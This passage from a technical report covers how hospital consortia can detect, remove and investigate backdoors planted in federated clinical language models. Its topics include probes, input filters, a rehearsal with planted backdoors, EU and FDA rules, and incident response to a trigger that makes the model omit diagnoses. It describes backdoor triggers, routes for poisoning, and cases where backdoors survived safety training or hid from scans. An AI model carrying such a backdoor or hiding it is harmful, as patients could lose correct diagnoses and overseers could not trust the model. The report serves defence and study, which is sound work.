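Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. A linear probe looks for a direction in these numbers that separates triggered inputs from clean ones:

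$$v = \bar h_{\text{triggered}} - \bar h_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = v^{\top}h$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation for each group, and a high score means that a new input resembles the triggered ones. In TrojAI tests on 40 language models, the probes had an average AUC of 0.935. The probe for each backdoor used the layer that scored best in those same tests, so this average is somewhat optimistic.

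The probes reached an AUC of 0.998 when training had placed the attacker's output directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the output could appear anywhere later in the text. In both cases, the researchers needed labelled examples of triggered inputs to build the probes, so this method can detect a known backdoor but cannot find an unknown one.

A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labelled triggers, breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Reese and colleagues used this method to compare a clean and a backdoored question-answering model. Some layers differed between the models, but they also differed on harmless inputs, so the researchers could not identify a feature for the backdoor.

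A backdoor may use the same components as the model's normal behaviour, so there may be no separate mechanism to find. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied triggers that made models switch languages. Of the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten most involved in the model's normal choice of output language.

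### Filtering notes during use

An input filter checks each note before the model's answer reaches a clinician. ONION uses a separate language model to find words that make a sentence unnatural, then removes them. It does not need access to the clinical model. RAP, another filter, adds a specially prepared word to the input and checks whether the model's confidence falls as expected, because a strong trigger may keep it high.

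Other filters make small changes to an input and compare the model's responses with its responses to known clean inputs. Reese and colleagues note that these filters become more accurate when their designers make assumptions about the trigger. The paper gives detailed results for one method that inspects activations, but it was tested only on images, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work on clinical notes.

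Removing unusual words would be risky in a hospital because they might be rare drugs or diagnoses. It would also do little against a trigger that is a normal clinical phrase. A safer filter would leave the note unchanged and send it to a person for coding or review.

Most alarms would be false, as when screening training records. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of clean notes and one note in 10,000 contains the trigger, staff would review about 100 clean notes for each triggered one.

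### Removing a backdoor

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the model further on clean notes, but the evidence on whether this works conflicts. It largely removed the backdoor that the dishonest server planted in Zhu and colleagues' study. But Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. One kind, training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect.

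The type of trigger may explain part of the difference, since Zhu and colleagues used an ordinary request rather than a rare phrase. If testers know the trigger, they can add notes that pair it with the correct answer, but this might not affect other triggers.

Pruning removes parameters or units that seem unnecessary on clean inputs, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. In a clinical model, units that are inactive on most notes may be needed for rare diseases. If the model uses the same attention heads to process the trigger and normal language, removing those heads could damage ordinary performance.

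It is also hard to know what to remove. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. Scanning those weights had exposed the trigger, but the backdoor did not depend on them. In Lelle's adapters, by contrast, overwriting the activations of one type of matrix in the middle and later layers reduced the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%. This experiment on how the backdoor worked required knowing the trigger and did not permanently repair the model.

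Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. They warn that attempting it reduces performance on clean inputs somewhat, even if the model never had a backdoor. With LoRA, a consortium can discard the adapter and train a new one without the suspected source. This removes a backdoor stored only in the adapter, but not one in the starting model.

### Rehearsing with planted backdoors

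These results don't show how well a particular consortium's defences would work on its own notes. Reese and colleagues found that detectors often failed when moved to another type of data. A consortium can measure how well its own defences work by planting backdoors in a sealed copy of its system.

TrojAI offers a model for such a rehearsal. Its organisers created 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They kept some of the models secret and tested the competitors' detectors on isolated machines without an internet connection. A hospital consortium could do the same on a smaller scale:

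1. The consortium copies the training system to isolated machines. No model from the rehearsal may enter clinical use.
2. An independent team plants backdoors in some training runs and leaves others clean. The effect can be harmless, such as adding an unused code, but some runs should test an omitted diagnosis.
3. The team covers every route that matters, including a dishonest hospital, poisoned records at honest hospitals, the server and the starting model. Its triggers should include ordinary clinical phrases.
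4. The defenders fix their alarm thresholds in advance and run every check without knowing which runs contain backdoors.
5. The independent team reveals the answers, and both teams examine the misses and false alarms.

The consortium should record the following results for each defence and for all of them together.

| Result | How to report it |
|---|---|
| Planted backdoors found | Number found and planted, with an interval, for each route and type of trigger |
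| Attack success rate | Before and after each defence, with an interval and the rate for a clean model |
| Clean performance | For each hospital and patient group, including small groups |
| Honest hospitals wrongly excluded | Number of rounds in which each hospital lost its update |
| False alarms | Number of clean models flagged and staff time spent checking them |

For $x$ successes in $n$ trials, the Wilson interval gives a reasonable range even when $n$ is small:

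$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{x}{n}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96. If a backdoor works on 192 of 200 triggered notes, the interval for its success rate is 92% to 98%. If the defences find 18 of 20 planted backdoors, the interval for the detection rate is 70% to 97%. Testing more notes narrows the first interval, but narrowing the second requires planting more backdoors.

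The consortium should report results separately for each hospital, since a low average exclusion rate could hide a specialist centre that the filter excludes in every run. Training time will limit the rehearsal. Twenty backdoored and twenty clean runs would take 40 weeks at the Taiwanese project's speed if the consortium ran them one after another. Smaller models would train faster, but a detector that works on a small model can fail on a larger one, as Lelle's weight check did.

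The detection rate applies only to backdoors like the planted ones. Khilar's method would have achieved perfect detection in a rehearsal with only ordinary backdoors, even though disguised ones defeated it. The independent team should therefore know the defences and try to evade them, although a real attacker might still find a method the team missed.

A consortium cannot assume that a sufficiently thorough scan would find every backdoor. Khilar summarises proofs that someone who sets a model's parameters directly can, in certain types of network, hide a backdoor from any practical inspection. A dishonest server operator or hospital can edit parameters in this way. The proofs do not cover every model, or attackers who can only poison training records.

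## Approval, records and response to a suspected backdoor

Regulators in the EU and the United States expect manufacturers to protect medical AI against poisoned training data, but in a federated project the manufacturer may never see the training records.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be accurate, robust and secure, with measures against data poisoning and model poisoning where appropriate. The Act uses "model poisoning" for tampering with pre-trained components, such as a consortium's starting model. A hospital's manipulated update is neither training data nor a pre-trained component, so Article 15 does not mention it specifically, but the article's general duty to resist tampering probably covers it.

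The AI Act classes a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, most such devices need this assessment, including decision support software. Manufacturers may certify some low-risk devices themselves, and these do not count as high-risk under the Act. Manufacturers of high-risk devices must comply with both the AI Act and device law.

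The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed its high-risk requirements for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The requirements for a separate list of high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027. The amendments were in force by 29 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They allow the European Commission to limit individual AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. The duties could change again before 2028, because a pending Commission proposal would make device law the main framework.

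A system already on the market before 2 August 2028 must comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amended article does not specify whether another round of federated training counts as a significant change.

### What the FDA asks for

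The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets binding cybersecurity duties for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The FDA's more specific advice on AI is not binding. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance, warns that attackers could inject malicious data or embed backdoors during training. It suggests countering poisoning by authenticating and cleaning the data, looking for anomalies and using cryptographic fingerprints. The FDA still marked the guidance as a draft in July 2026 and had put the final version on its lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year.

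Some of the draft's advice does little against backdoors. The minimum testing it recommends is fuzz testing, which feeds malformed input to the software, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. Neither is likely to find a trigger, which can be a normal clinical phrase. The draft also suggests multi-party computation to protect against forged data, but hiding the hospitals' data from one another makes forged data harder to notice unless the computation also runs a filter.

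This suggestion is the closest the draft's cybersecurity section comes to federated training, which it does not name. A recital in the AI Act comes about as close, since it mentions technology that brings algorithms to the data as a way to protect privacy. Neither passage covers how a consortium should check its hospitals' updates.

A federated model changes whenever the hospitals retrain it. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes that a manufacturer plans in advance. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A consortium's plan could include retraining without an excluded hospital and the tests that the new model must pass. Without such a plan, a model with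 the backdoor removed might have to wait for another review.

The rules for starting models are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments by 19 October on a discussion paper about generative AI devices. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026). One idea is a master file, through which the supplier of a starting model would give information directly to the FDA. The file would not authorise the model, and the company seeking approval for a device would still have to show that the device is safe (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

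### Clinical text tools outside US device review

Some decision support software is not legally a medical device in the United States. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance, sets out four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as discharge summaries.
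3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The table applies these criteria to several text tools. The entries for mortality prediction and billing codes are inferences, because the guidance does not discuss those tools.

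| Tool | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Suggests several possible diagnoses for a doctor to review | Outside device review, if the doctor can check the basis |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and proposes one diagnosis | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours | Device under FDA oversight |
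| Predicts death in hospital from intensive-care notes | Probably a device under FDA oversight |
| Answers patients' medical questions | Not covered by this exclusion, which is only for professionals' tools |
| Only proposes billing codes | Probably outside device review, as administrative software |

Open-ended language models are harder to classify. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, an interpretation by the consultancy Hardian Health, argues that they may count as medical devices because a user can ask for a single diagnosis for a particular patient.

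A tool with a backdoor can harm patients even if it is not subject to device review. A doctor may be able to check the basis for every diagnosis on a list and still not notice that pulmonary embolism is missing. Abtahi and colleagues find that tests of resistance to attack are rarely mandatory, even for tools that regulators review. A consortium therefore needs its own evidence that a tool resists attack, whatever the tool's legal status.

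### What the consortium should keep on file

A literature search found no federated clinical consortium that had published its admission rules or its procedure for responding to a suspected backdoor. The arrangements below are therefore proposals based on the attacks and defences already described.

Before a hospital joins, the consortium should confirm who can change the hospital's training records, labels and software, and who can log in to its training machine. It should also check the hospital's record count, which may determine the hospital's weight in the average. The hospital should name a person responsible for security and agree to cooperate with investigations even after it leaves. The consortium should repeat these checks when the hospital changes its record system or training machine.

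No single party may be allowed to see all the evidence, so several parties have to hold it.

| Evidence | What it should include | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and security checks | Access lists, software versions, record counts and the date of the last check | Each hospital, with a signed summary at the consortium office |
| Starting model | Supplier, version, fingerprint and test results | Manufacturer, with the fingerprint at every hospital |
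| Training records | A frozen copy of the records used, their origins and the results of screening | Each hospital |
| Updates | The signed update from each hospital in each round | The hospital, with an encrypted copy at an outside custodian |
| Model versions | The model after every round, its fingerprint and the hospitals that took part | Server operator and at least one hospital |
| Filter decisions | Each exclusion, the reason and the hospital's explanation | Whoever runs the filter, with a summary for the hospital concerned |
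| Test results | Clean performance by hospital, and results of the planted-backdoor rehearsal | Independent testers, with summaries for the manufacturer |
| Clinical use | The note, the model's answer, the version and the time | Each hospital that uses the model |

The consortium office can keep a shared register of fingerprints, dates and holders without seeing any patient text. If a hospital later produces a frozen file, investigators can compare its fingerprint with the register.

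The outside custodian matters because a dishonest hospital could claim to have lost its updates. LoRA updates should need little storage. A Fed-MedLoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B is about 168 MB at four bytes per parameter, so eight hospitals would produce about 27 GB over 20 rounds. Full updates to the same model would need about 5.1 TB. Because updates can reveal patient text, the custodian should not hold the decryption keys. The consortium could require two independent parties to approve any access.

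Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning in a federated system could go undetected for more than a year, so a consortium that deleted its logs after six months might have nothing left to investigate. It would be safer to keep the training evidence for as long as the model is in use and for several years afterwards, subject to privacy law.

### From the first suspicion to an earlier version

Suppose eight hospitals have used a shared model for eight months to list diagnoses in discharge notes. A doctor notices that the model has omitted pulmonary embolism from several notes with the same template heading. The hospitals should act to protect patients before they know whether the cause is sabotage, an ordinary error or an accidental shortcut.

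Each hospital should be able to switch the model off without permission from the others. If stopping it completely would cause harm, staff can keep using it but check every diagnosis list against the full record until the investigation ends. Staff need to have practised working without the model, or switching it off will create new risks.

To preserve evidence, the hospitals should copy the running version of the model, its settings and its usage logs before anyone replaces it. They should also suspend automatic deletion and freeze their training records. Only a small group should know the suspected trigger at this stage, because the person responsible may work at one of the hospitals.

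Before hospitals return to the previous release, testers should run notes with the suspected trigger through it, because it may contain the same backdoor. The models saved after each training round are useful for the investigation but should not be used for patient care unless they have passed clinical validation. If the backdoor came with the starting model, every version may contain it, and the hospitals should work without the model.

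### Finding the rounds and hospitals involved

Investigators can run the same triggered notes through the model saved after each round. If the omission rate is about 9% up to round 12 and 40% after round 13, they should look closely at round 13 and the rounds just before it. This narrows down the time but not the source, because all eight hospitals may have taken part in every round.

If the consortium used plain averaging and kept the separate updates, it can recompute round 13 eight times without new training, leaving out a different hospital each time. If the omission rate stays near 9% only when hospital 6 is left out, that hospital's update probably introduced the backdoor. Hospital 6 may still have acted honestly, since someone may have poisoned its records without its knowledge. The test can miss a backdoor that two hospitals planted together, or one that was built up slowly over many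 rounds.

Secure aggregation prevents this comparison because the server never sees the separate updates. The hospitals could still reopen the round if they had kept their masks. In the earlier example with three hospitals, A sent 3.30, the sum of its change of 0.10 and masks of +5.30 and −2.10. If A claimed its change was 0.02, it would have to lie about a mask it shared with B or C, and the other hospital's copy would not match. If A and B colluded, they could agree on a false mask and shift part of the change between themselves, but not to C. Reopening a round removes its privacy protection, so an independent investigator should do it. If nobody kept the masks or the unmasked updates, investigators can trace the change only to the group.

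Retraining the model without each hospital in turn does not require the old updates. But a dishonest hospital that knew about the investigation could behave honestly during retraining, so none of the new models would contain the backdoor. Freezing the training records makes it harder to swap poisoned records for clean ones, but retraining on them cannot reproduce a change that the attacker made directly to an update.

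A consortium of eight hospitals could make a backdoor easier to trace by running secure aggregation in two groups of four. A suspicious sum would then narrow the search to four hospitals. But each sum would combine fewer hospitals' changes, which weakens privacy.

### Retraining, patient review and notification

The consortium can retrain from the last version before the suspected hospital's first harmful update, leaving out that hospital's updates. If it doesn't know when the attack began, it should retrain from a trusted initial model. Removing the backdoor from the existing model is less dependable. The replacement needs full validation, including at the excluded hospital if that hospital will keep using it, because the model may now work less well on its patients.

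Patient review is much easier if investigators know the trigger. Suppose the hospitals processed 400,000 notes in the eight months, and the template heading appears in one note in 10,000. Staff would check only 40 notes, which would take two hours at three minutes each. If the trigger is unknown, they could run all the notes through the replacement model and review those on which the two models disagree. A disagreement rate of 2% would mean 8,000 notes and 400 hours of work. Staff should start with conditions where finding a missed diagnosis could still change treatment.

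The hospitals need to tell one another and the manufacturer about the suspected fault as soon as they have preserved the evidence, even if investigators have not yet found the culprit. In the United States, manufacturers must monitor their devices and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, according to the agency's draft guidance. Separate reporting rules cover corrections and removals. These duties do not apply to software outside the legal definition of a device, so the consortium's contract should state who informs patients and other users. The hospitals' privacy officers also need to know if investigators open updates that may reveal patient text.

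### Who is responsible

Under device law, the manufacturer is generally responsible, but a federated consortium may have no obvious manufacturer. For example, eight hospitals might train a model together, pay a university to run the server and let a software company put the model into their record systems. If the company sells the product under its own name, it will probably be the manufacturer, even though it cannot inspect the training records. It is less clear who the manufacturer is if the hospitals distribute the model among themselves.

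A server operator that only adds masked numbers has little control over the result, while one that chooses the filter and excludes hospitals helps to shape the model. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of its components and services, and the 2026 amendments to the Act made breaches of this duty subject to fines. It is unsettled whether a hospital that contributes updates counts as such a supplier.

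A contract that makes the hospital responsible for a backdoor pay all the costs may be useless if secure aggregation prevents anyone from identifying that hospital. The members could agree to split the initial costs of retraining and patient review in fixed proportions, then recover the money if they can later prove who was responsible. The contract should also say who can exclude a hospital and how it can appeal, because a filter may have wrongly flagged the hospital's updates as an attack when its patients are just unusual.
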